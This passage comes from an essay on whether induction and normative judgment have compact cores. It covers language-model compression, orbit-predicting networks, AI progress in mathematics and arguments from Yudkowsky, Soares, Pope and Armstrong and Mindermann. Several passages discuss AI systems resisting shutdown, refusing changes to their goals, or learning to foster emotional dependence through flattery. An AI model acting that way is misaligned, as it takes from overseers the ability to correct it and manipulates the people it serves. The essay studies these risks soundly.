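The problem with length may come from how these Transformers encoded position. Young and Witbrock (2024) point out in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* that the models used a fixed code for each position in a sequence and had not been trained on the codes for positions beyond 256. A different encoding might have helped. In that case, the problem wouldn't be a limit of Transformers in general, but it would still show how much a supposedly universal learner can depend on a small design choice.

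Grau-Moya and colleagues do not claim that their networks are universal. They also note that random programs rarely do anything people care about, whereas language models train on text that people wrote for their own purposes. Ordinary text may be better training data for human tasks, but a learner that needs it relies on assumptions that humans have found useful.

### A text model that compresses pictures and speech

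One way to test transfer is to have a language model predict data other than text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) did this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained mainly on text. The model was given a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, used the model's predictions to compress the data into files about as long in bits as the model's total log loss.

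The table gives the size of each compressed file as a percentage of the original. PNG is a standard format for images and FLAC for sound, while LZMA2 is a general-purpose compressor.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| Small Transformer trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
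| Chinchilla | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Chinchilla, counting its own size | 14,008.3% | 14,048.0% | 14,021.0% |

The paper's abstract gives better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. On either set of figures, a model trained on text compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. That is less impressive given that LZMA2 also slightly beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech, but Chinchilla clearly beat LZMA2 too.

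The small Transformer, which had 3.2 million parameters and was trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and speech. So Chinchilla's advantage came from its size, its wider training data or both, and not simply from the Transformer design. Chinchilla's parameters stayed fixed during the test, but its compression improved as it read further into each piece, so it was picking up the patterns of images and sound from the input itself. This is some of the best evidence for a learned method that works outside its original domain.

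Chinchilla's success at compressing speech is not evidence that its method is compact, because the model itself takes up 140 gigabytes (at 2 bytes per parameter), 140 times as much as the data it compressed. It saves about 0.089 gigabytes per gigabyte of speech compared with LZMA2, so it would have to compress about 140 / 0.089 ≈ 1,600 gigabytes before the total savings equaled its own size. By the standard of minimum description length, Chinchilla is a terrible hypothesis about one gigabyte of speech, though it might be an excellent one about a very large archive.

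Delétang and colleagues mention another way to count, the prequential coding illustrated earlier with coin tosses. The sender transmits the short training program instead of the trained parameters, and the receiver trains an identical network while decoding the data. This measures the learning procedure rather than the learned method, which is what counting the parameters measures. But the training program is short because most of what the model learns comes from the data. The receiver's network would have none of Chinchilla's skill with images until it had trained on Chinchilla's text, so the sender would have to transmit that text as well.

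### The claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) say they have proved that training a language model approximates the universal prior, and that the model's predictions approximate those of Solomonoff induction.

1. Use the model to compress a text *x*, so that the compressed text is about as long as the model's total log loss.
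2. Write a program that contains the model and the compressed text. It restores *x* and then continues it, using a number called a random seed to choose among possible continuations.
3. Build the model into the universal computer, so that the program no longer has to contain it.
4. Add up 2^(−length) over the programs for all possible seeds. The sum is at most M(*x*), because it includes only some of the programs that print *x*, and it grows as the model's loss falls.
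5. Divide the sum for *x* plus one more word by the sum for *x*. The result is the model's own probability for that word, times a factor that cancels out.

The third step hides the effect of the model's size. Chinchilla's parameters take about 1.1 trillion bits, so on an ordinary computer each of these programs would be about that much longer and its weight would be 2^(1.1 trillion) times smaller. The steps would also work for a model that gives every word the same probability. Its sum would also be at most M(*x*), and the division would return that model's useless predictions.

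Sterkenburg's objection that any computable method approximates Solomonoff's rule on a computer designed to suit it applies fully here. We already knew from measuring the loss that a language model has a much lower loss than a model that treats all words alike. The proof does not guarantee that the remaining gap closes, and Putnam's argument shows that it cannot close for every computable pattern.

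Wan and Mei also derive the practical suggestion of showing a model the examples it is least confident about. In their tests, this improved the sorting of spam, emotions and news stories. The result is useful, but many theories of learning predict that surprising examples teach more than familiar ones.

Young and Witbrock treat the same idea as a hypothesis to test. They cite proofs that Transformers can in principle imitate any computer as evidence for it. They also cite evidence against it from experiments in which Transformers generalized well on tasks that need only a small fixed memory, but worse on tasks that need more. They suggest that a Transformer may be closer to a mixture of simple machines with limited memory than to a mixture of all programs. Such a learner could do well in many subjects but would miss patterns that a short program with more memory could generate.

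### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that also governs comets, tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them.

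They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions. They then *fine-tuned* the network, meaning that they trained it a little further on new data, to output the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law this is

F ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

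where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. If the network had already worked out gravity for itself, a few examples should have been enough.

The forces the network predicted were badly wrong. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched these predictions, and repeated the search on five different samples of solar systems. They got five different laws, all nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a simple learner the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search found Newton's law all five times. They conclude that the network relied on separate rules of thumb rather than a single law.

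A possible objection is that the test was unfair, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by adding two known forces from each test system to the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and it too produced a wrong law. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises a different worry in its subtitle, that invasive ways of adapting a network corrupt the physics inside it. If so, a failure after fine-tuning would not prove that the network had never learned the law.

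Results from the board game Othello were more mixed. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network to predict legal moves, and the predicted moves were legal more than 99% of the time. On new tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. They seemed to have learned only as much about the board as predicting legal moves required. Some of that knowledge still carried over to a new task. After fine-tuning to identify which player had more pieces on the board, a Transformer that had trained on moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not.

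Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found out why the orbit network had failed to learn gravity. The original design divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and it never learned this well enough to calculate distances. They instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the network would learn to recover from small errors. The network then predicted orbits well, but they found that it had learned Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's gravity.

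Newtonian force appeared clearly in the network's internal activity only when the network's input was limited to no more than the last two positions. The test was how accurately a simple formula could calculate the force from that activity.

| Positions the network could see | Score for Newton's force | Score for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

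This gives some support to the idea of a simple core, because the assumption that the next state depends only on the recent past is short and holds in much of physics. The network also needed no built-in information about gravity. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need exactly two.

The network also predicted orbits more accurately when it could see 100 positions, because a fitted ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Someone who chose between the designs by cross-validation on orbits would therefore have picked the Keplerian one. This is a problem for the idea that reality corrects faulty ways of forming beliefs, because it corrects them only where they lead to bad predictions, and ellipses predict orbits very well. The training data would favour a Newtonian model only if it included something that ellipses cannot predict, such as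 falling apples.

Broader training has helped only in some cases. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five network designs on eight kinds of physical process and found that more complex data, earlier training and larger size improved some results but did not make the networks reliable under new conditions. By contrast, Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence*, report that a network trained on simulations carried over to real turbulence in a laboratory. That network succeeded on a new source of data, though both sources involve moving fluids.

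### What the strongest models can do

These physics networks are small and narrow compared with the leading language models of 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that only a few years ago people mocked language models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. By mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

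Results since then have gone far beyond school competitions. djbinder reports that in the few months before December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the prime numbers, while working with the company's internal models. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these results cover most broad areas of mathematics and that each took about three hours of ordinary computing on average.

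Memorization cannot explain this, since there were no answers to memorize. But a new problem can still belong to a familiar domain. *Far transfer* means success in a domain that has little in common with the ones a learner trained on. These models had read a great deal of mathematics and physics, and companies also train them on problems whose answers a computer can check. Their success could come from very broad training combined with a strong ability to recombine what they learned.

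The mathematician Roman Sauer gives an example that illustrates both possibilities in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). One of his favourite tricks replaces a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it in another. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that, in Sauer's words, "could not be farther apart". The trick came from people, but noticing that it would work on two such different problems is much of what we mean by mathematical insight. It looks like the habit Ngo saw in scientists of carrying ideas from one field into another.

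Worlds with invented laws of physics provide a better test of far transfer, because knowledge of the real world doesn't supply the answer and can mislead. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models to work out the laws of motion in simulated worlds by running experiments on moving bodies. The strongest models passed in only half of the worlds, and they consistently failed when the explanation involved something hidden.

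Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, made the task harder by not telling the models what to look for. In one world, for instance, heavier objects might fall more slowly. The models could move objects and build tools, but had to notice anything odd themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra discovered 16.7% of the laws, and the other eleven models discovered none. According to the records, models often did not investigate strange events or identified only part of a law.

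The best of the twelve models, GPT-6 Astra, found about one in six of the hidden laws, in the same year that AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics. Part of this gap must arise because the models weren't given a question, and deciding what to investigate is a different skill from answering. Still, a system with a general method for finding patterns should be good at noticing when its expectations fail. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the other models suggests that this ability is improving, but it seems far behind the ability to solve problems that someone has already stated.

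Some models are also weak at choosing between hypotheses. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), models had to find formulas for scientific data. The weaker models came up with formulas as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones. A simple core of induction is supposed to choose well among hypotheses that fit the data. The score also depended on whether a formula respected the physical constraints of its subject, so neither a close fit nor a short formula was enough, as Norton would expect.

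### One ability behind many benchmarks

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) uses this pattern to put many models and tests on a single scale. It gives each model one number for capability and each test one number for difficulty, so it can compare models that never took the same tests.

The capability scale gives each model one number by design, so its usefulness does not show that a single core ability produces the scores. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar point about human mental tests in 1916. If there are thousands of unrelated small abilities and each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests will share about half of their abilities. Their scores will then have a correlation of about 0.5, which produces a common factor even though there is no general ability.

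There is an even simpler reason to expect a common factor in AI models. Developers who spend more on training usually give a model more parameters and more data on many subjects, so even separate skills would improve together. To tell whether a model has learned a general method or many separate skills, researchers have to train it in one domain and test it in another, as Vafa and colleagues did on a small scale.

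### Whether better algorithms are converging on a principle

The learning procedure itself may be getting closer to a compact principle. It has improved quickly. Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computing each year to train a model to the same level. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times for models from 2023 to 2025, compared with about three times in an older study of 2012 to 2023. The higher figure includes improvements to training after the main stage, and measures how fast developers catch up with a level others have already reached.

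Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR used OpenAI's data to calculate that the log loss (prediction error) of the company's models on unseen computer code had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Log loss on unseen code is close to a direct measure of inductive skill, but only for one kind of data.

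The progress behind any of these rates could have come from one deep idea or many small ones. For example, ten unrelated improvements that each make training 20% more efficient would together make it about 6.2 times as efficient (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), close to Epoch AI's yearly figure.

There is some evidence that a few large changes mattered most. The EA Crux Project's *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, a secondary summary, reports an analysis in which two innovations account for 91% of the gains in efficiency at the largest scale: the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule for dividing computing power between a larger network and more data. This counts against the view that progress came from accumulating a great many tricks. But the Chinchilla rule is about allocating computing power rather than making inferences. In the same analysis, these innovations also helped very little at small scales, whereas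 a principle of good induction should help small learners too.

More recent gains seem to depend partly on what developers train models to do. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability scale began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. That method is general and simple to state, but someone has to supply the tasks and a way to score the answers. This is much easier in mathematics and programming than in settings where nobody has defined the problem.

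## The case that normative judgment has no comparable core

A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it cannot check in the same way whether a system has good values. *Normative judgment* is judgment about what people ought to do, value or believe, rather than about what is the case. A doctor makes an inductive judgment when she predicts that a treatment will prolong a patient's life by a month, and a normative one when she decides that the extra month is worth the pain.

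The claim that values have no simple core can mean that nobody could state good values briefly (the compactness test), that no brief principle is enough to work out what people want (the sufficiency test), or that training would not instil the right values even if someone could state them (the attainability test). These three claims need separate arguments.

### Feedback on beliefs and feedback on aims

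Yudkowsky's main argument is that training can correct a system's false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing similar corrects its goals. In the list of dangers on MIRI's website, he writes that the choice of goals has "unbounded degrees of freedom and multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints". A fixpoint here is a set of goals that an agent would keep after thinking it over.

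Suppose an agent wants only to make paperclips. It will judge any proposed change to its goals by how many paperclips would result, so it will reject nearly every change. An agent devoted to human welfare will refuse to become a paperclip maker because that would be bad for human welfare. Both agents can be consistent and know all the facts. If they disagreed about a comet's orbit, they could settle it by watching the comet, but no observation would settle their disagreement about what to want.

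Later defenders of the argument have added the example of a model trained on logarithm problems whose answers nearly all began with 2. The model learns to favor answers that begin with 2. When it later designs a bridge, this habit leads it to get a logarithm wrong, and its simulation of the bridge in a storm makes no sense. It can trace the error and drop the habit. It has a reason to do so whatever its goals are, because wrong logarithms get in the way of almost any project.

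Suppose developers try to teach a model to be kind, but the people rating its answers are swayed by flattery. The model ends up wanting both to be kind and to make people emotionally dependent on it. It may notice the second desire, but that desire doesn't cause a practical failure, such as a bridge collapsing. Whether the model tries to get rid of the desire depends on what else it wants. It might instead give up the kindness, or blend the two desires into something new.

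Training for ability also tolerates mistakes that training for values does not. If engineers accidentally train a model on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, it will know little about the weather but will still have learned a lot. A mistake in the feedback about values can teach the model the wrong values.

More data does not necessarily help, because raters tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly. Yudkowsky points out that the best explanation of people's ratings is one that predicts their errors too. Minimum description length shows how this could affect a learner. Suppose raters choose between an honest answer and a flattering one, and choose the flattering one 5% of the time. The rule "raters prefer honesty" needs about 0.286 bits per rating to record the exceptions. If a longer rule also specifies when raters fall for flattery, predicts every rating and takes 1,000 more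 bits to state, it gives the shorter total after

1,000 / 0.286 ≈ 3,500 ratings

Each additional rating of this kind is more evidence for the longer rule. The networks that switched from using a digit's shape to using its watermark went wrong in much the same way.

### How strong the asymmetry is

Feedback does correct a language model's beliefs about values, because the model has to predict what people will praise, forgive and condemn, and its loss goes up when it predicts wrongly. Soares accepts that language models can learn to answer moral questions as well as they answer any others, but he considers this little evidence either way about alignment. He imagines a company that trains a system on moral dilemmas, gets correct answers and concludes that alignment was easy. The system then becomes much more capable and starts trying to avoid shutdown.

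Soares is right that knowing what people value is different from caring about it, but his reply narrows the argument. If ordinary induction can discover human values, however complicated they are, the remaining problem is to make a system act on them.

One solution would be a system whose goal is to do what its designers intend. A mistake about their intentions would then be a factual mistake, and the system would have the same reason to correct it as to correct an error in its logarithms. This goal takes one sentence to state, so it looks like a candidate for a compact core of alignment.

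Yudkowsky thinks accepting shutdown conflicts with competent planning, because an agent that its operators have switched off can't achieve much. He reports that researchers at MIRI looked for a formula describing an agent that accepts being switched off but does not seek it, and never found a consistent one. He compares training a capable system to accept shutdown to training a system that has mastered arithmetic to believe 222 + 222 = 555. The failure to find a formula is some evidence that the problem is hard. But Yudkowsky doesn't have a formula for the core of intelligence either, and he still expects training to find that core.

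The contrast between beliefs and aims is also less sharp than the bridge example suggests. Training didn't correct the network that learned Kepler's ellipses for failing to learn Newton's gravity, because ellipses predicted its data very well. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that two networks can do equally well in training, compute their answers in essentially different ways and therefore behave differently on new cases. This applies to skills as well as aims. But a system that relied on ellipses would later make bad predictions about falling apples, which would give it a reason to look for a better theory, while a system with slightly wrong goals might never encounter anything that gave it a reason to correct them.

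Even if nothing corrects a system's aims, they may not be very far from the right ones to begin with. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the possibility that today's models behave well because of a tangle of alien drives. He finds it plausible that similar tangles could make more powerful systems behave at least as well. He notes that image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes that no human would.

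evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, gives an Anthropic researcher's view that most current language models are pretty well aligned. Asked to choose between the values that one of them, Claude 3 Opus, would reach on ideal reflection and those that a typical human would reach, he would find it a close call. He nevertheless remains very worried about future models. The feedback argument gives a reason for that worry, since small errors in values may persist as capabilities grow, but it does not tell us how large the errors will be or how much harm they would do.

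### The evidence from human evolution

Human evolution is the main example of abilities carrying over to new environments while aims do not. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, and it produced people who can walk on the Moon but who also use contraception. Soares points out that people now understand what spreads their genes and could in principle eat and have sex only for that purpose, but they don't want to. Thoughtful people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but few want to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction.

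People's responses to their own outdated instincts show the same difference. Adrenaline helps a person escape from a tiger, but it can ruin a maths exam, so students learn to calm themselves down. Sexual desire no longer leads to reproduction as reliably as it once did, but most people don't regard this as an error to correct.

Human evolution shows that a training process may be unable to instill even a simple goal. Biologists may not be able to write a simple equation for an animal's fitness, but "leave as many copies of your genes as possible" is a short instruction, and natural selection never gave humans that goal. Yudkowsky concludes that training a system on an exact and simple measure of success does not make it pursue that measure.

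He also emphasizes that the gap opened late. By his rough dating, farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and it did not immediately break the link between human desires and reproduction. Much later, contraception and other technologies broke many such links in a short time. Someone who had checked whether humans were aligned with fitness during most of that period might have been reassured.

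Pope (2023) replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this happened because of a peculiarity of evolution. Natural selection shapes a learning system rather than training minds directly. Each animal's brain then learns for a lifetime, and nearly everything it has learned is lost when the animal dies. At a conservative two updates per second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes about one.

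Culture let people pass on some of this learning. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. He thinks this explains the sudden growth in human abilities. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model, so they have no comparable wasted learning to recover.

Pope's explanation of the gap between human aims and reproductive fitness matters more here. He argues that each person learns from scratch, guided by rewards such as sweetness and affection, which don't refer to fitness. A modern person and a prehistoric one are therefore the results of two training runs on different data. The argument about AI requires a single system that was trained in one environment and behaves differently in another, and Pope denies that humans are such a system.

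Pope says a developer could reproduce the human case only by building a learner whose rewards made no reference to human values, giving it billions of times as much optimization as the process that built it, and leaving it unsupervised. He compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Other companies would never build cars that way, so they can learn nothing from its cars about the risk of explosions.

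Pope infers that once we understand why something happened in evolution, and know that the cause is absent from AI, we should stop citing evolution altogether in forecasts about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, because historical examples rarely share every mechanism with the case being argued about.

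Pope shows that evolution is a poor guide to how large or sudden the gap in AI might be, but his reply does not remove the weaker lesson that a process can select hard for something and produce minds that want something else. Part of his contrast between evolution and AI training has also weakened since 2023, because developers now train models heavily on rewards for correct mathematics and working code, and those rewards do not involve human values. But developers also train the same models on how to treat people, and evolution had no counterpart to that training.

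Pope still considers rapid progress possible, for example if AIs begin to do much of the research on AI. He expects alignment methods to keep working if that happens. He lists eight such methods and eleven advances in capability, and expects none of them to interfere badly with one another. His forecast is reasonable for familiar kinds of improvement, but it is less reassuring about a system that changes its own way of thinking.

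Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reviews the dispute in "'Sharp Left Turn' discourse: An opinionated review" (2025). He agrees that evolution is not a great analogy for building AI, since human developers can watch what their systems do and intervene. But he thinks the pessimists have a good point about *autonomous learning*, in which a system develops new ideas by itself instead of absorbing what people already know. Such a system can check whether its ideas fit together and whether its inventions work. Its discoveries may also give it options that nobody considered when training its values. On this view, how well values generalize depends on what sort of learner developers build, so we can't infer it from the history of one species.

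### Inferring aims from behaviour

If training doesn't produce the right aims by itself, a system might learn them by watching people. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observing someone's behaviour is not enough to infer what they want, even with a preference for short explanations.

They make the observer's task as easy as possible by supposing that it already knows the person's *policy*, π, meaning what she would do in every situation. They then divide the person into two parts. Her *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1 for how desirable she finds it. Her *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, and so contains all her skill, bad habits and irrationality. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if

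p(R) = π

Any reward function R can fit a given policy π, because there is a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra assumption.

Consider a chess player who loses every game. In a typical one, she takes a pawn with her queen and her opponent then captures the queen. The obvious explanation is that she wants to win and plays badly. Another is that she wants to lose and plays well. Armstrong and Mindermann construct this second kind of explanation by defining −p as the planner that reverses the reward function it receives and then does whatever p would do:

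−p(R) = p(−R)

If she has the planner −p and the reward function −R, the two reversals cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

They also describe three *degenerate* pairs, which fit the behaviour without explaining it in any useful way.

| What she wants | How she plans | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Badly | (p, R) |
| To lose | Well | (−p, −R) |
| Nothing, since every action has reward 0 | She makes her usual moves whatever the rewards are | (p_π, 0) |
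| To make exactly the moves she makes, each with reward 1, and all others 0 | She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | (p_g, R_π) |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes, each with reward −1, and all others 0 | She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | (−p_g, −R_π) |

All five explanations imply that she will take the pawn, and they also imply the same moves everywhere else in every possible game, so watching more games can't help distinguish between them.

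### Why simplicity does not help

Occam's razor gives little reason to favour the first explanation, as Armstrong and Mindermann show using Kolmogorov complexity. Applying p to R produces π, so a program for any pair that fits can be turned into a program for π with a few extra lines. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair needs only a program for π and a few extra lines, so all three are close to the minimum. The pair in which she wants to lose needs only two more minus signs than the pair in which she wants to win.

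What counts as "a few lines" depends on the programming language, as in Solomonoff's theory. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if short programs in it can perform operations such as reversing a reward function or finding its highest value. They admit that someone could contrive a language in which the correct pair has the code "0" and all other pairs have enormously long codes. But the designer of that language would already have to know the correct pair.

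Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair of planner and reward is probably much more complicated than the degenerate ones. They support this with evidence rather than a proof. The correct pair has to specify how and to what extent people are irrational. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The correct pair has to specify how much of each offer reflects a real preference. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and one person may change her mind about what is rational after hearing an argument. So the correct pair seems to contain a lot of information that is not in the behaviour.

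### The contrast with prediction

A poor choice of language does much less lasting damage in prediction. A learner whose language favours the coin-toss hypothesis about emeralds by 1,000 bits still comes to expect green after about 1,000 green emeralds, and one whose language favours it by a million bits does so after about a million.

Now suppose a language makes the correct account of the chess player 1,000 bits longer than a degenerate one. Both give her behaviour the same probability, so that probability cancels when we compare them:

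P(correct | behaviour) / P(degenerate | behaviour) = 2^(K(degenerate) − K(correct)) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰

This formula does not include the number of games, so the odds against the correct account are still 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 after a million games.

Solomonoff's method has a regret of at most a fixed number of bits against any computable forecaster, however long the record. An observer with the wrong account of the chess player loses no bits, because that account predicts her moves perfectly. The error does harm when someone acts on it. If a win is worth 1 to her and a loss −1, a coach who believes that she wants to lose, and helps her do so, has a regret of 2 per game. The total reaches 200 after 100 games and grows without limit.

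A cautious coach could aim for draws, worth 0. The regret is then 1 per game whether she wants to win or to lose, which is half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for every policy, some reward function gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret.

An agent that predicts with Solomonoff's prior can also suffer unlimited regret if the prior makes it believe that a certain action leads to hell. But taking that action once would reveal the truth, whereas no observation of the chess player's behavior, in any circumstances, would distinguish between the five explanations.

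### Evidence beyond behaviour

The theorem still applies if we ask the chess player what she wants, because her answer is part of her behaviour. If she says "I wanted to win" and looks upset, the reversed explanation still fits, because the planner −p, given the reversed reward function, produces the same words and expression.

Her brain is a better source than her moves, because two planners can choose all the same moves and still work differently inside. A scan might show that she compares positions by her chances of winning before she moves, which would count against the explanation that she wants nothing and moves by habit. Interpreting the scan would still require an assumption about which kinds of brain activity count as wanting something, but that assumption could be short and might work for everyone.

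Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, argued in a 2019 reply that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning proves too much. Physicists divide the history of the world into laws and initial conditions, much as an observer divides a policy into a planner and a reward function. Physics also has degenerate divisions, such as one in which the laws do nothing and the initial conditions contain all of history. If these divisions are also nearly as simple as possible, then by the same reasoning Occam's razor should fail in physics, yet most people think it helps physicists find laws.

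This is a serious challenge to any claim that values are uniquely hard to infer. It also suggests a remedy, which is to look for goals inside the shortest program instead of comparing pairs by total length. The shortest program for the chess player's moves might itself contain a step that scores positions by the chance of winning, even if we then wrap it in a planner that is formally assigned no goal. However, someone would still have to decide which part of a program counts as a goal.

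People constantly judge what others want and how irrational they are, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few simple ones, with enough data, will be sufficient.

Suppose people usually succeed at easy everyday tasks when they want to. The chess player catches buses and cooks her dinner, so this assumption rules out the explanation that all her desires are the reverse of what they seem. She might still enjoy losing at chess and be otherwise normal. If we also assume that people usually tell the truth about what they want, her remark after the game becomes evidence of what she wanted.

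If a short list of such assumptions worked for everyone, it would be a compact principle for inferring preferences. The theorem shows that nobody can derive such a principle from simplicity alone, but it doesn't show that none exists.

The hope for a short list is in tension with the conjecture that the correct pair contains much more information than the policy. If some assumptions and the policy together determine the pair, then

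K(pair | π) ≤ K(assumptions) + constant

So if describing the correct pair takes a million more bits than describing the behaviour, the assumptions must contain about a million bits. A short list of assumptions can work only if an approximate answer is good enough, if the observer has further evidence such as brain scans, or if the correct pair is simpler than Armstrong and Mindermann think. An approximate answer may well be good enough for a chess coach, who doesn't need to know the exact strength of every bias to see that her pupil wants to win.

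### Moral particularism

Some philosophers deny that any set of principles, however long, could capture good moral judgment. Jonathan Dancy defends this view, *moral particularism*, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He argues that whether a fact counts for or against an action depends on the other facts. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I learn that you stole it from the library, I may have no reason to return it to you at all. Dancy thinks this can happen to almost any moral consideration, so no finite set of principles captures what a good judge knows.

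He supports the argument with an example about belief. If something looks red to me, I normally have a reason to believe it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue.

The comparison weakens Dancy's conclusion, because Bayes's rule handles this case easily: it is compact, yet it implies that the significance of an observation depends on everything else the observer believes. A compact moral principle could work in the same way. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on everyone's happiness, implies that returning a book is sometimes right and sometimes pointless. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have similarly argued that principles are compatible with variation in the force of reasons. Dancy therefore needs other grounds for rejecting utilitarianism and its rivals. Their conflicts with common moral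 opinion provide some, though philosophers disagree about how much weight such opinion deserves.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised a different problem in 2000. People learn to use words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. It is hard to see how they could do this if right actions had no pattern in common. Dancy answers that people may judge new cases by their resemblance to typical ones, without a rule that spells out which resemblances matter.

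A neural network could have a skill like that. But brains and networks are finite, so their skill has a finite description, even if it takes billions of numbers. Particularism is more defensible as the claim that the shortest description of good moral judgment is very long. If so, good moral judgment still has no simple core, but the examples of the book and the drug do little to show that the description is that long.

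### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that evolution had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everyone thinks they have reason to care for their children and return favours, and ancestors with these attitudes tended to leave more descendants. Darwin remarked that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

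Street argues against *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. She asks realists how evolution's influence on our values relates to these truths. If the two are unrelated, evolution could have pushed people towards the right values only by an extraordinary coincidence. If realists say instead that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors survive, Street answers that our values have a simpler explanation. Parents who cared for their children had more surviving children, whether or not the care was morally correct.

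Beliefs about cliffs and predators are different. Someone who thinks a cliff is level ground will probably die, and the best explanation of the death includes the fact that the cliff is there. Street's argument therefore extends Yudkowsky's point about feedback to the whole history of human values. Natural selection acted strongly against some values, but because of their effects on reproduction, not because they were false.

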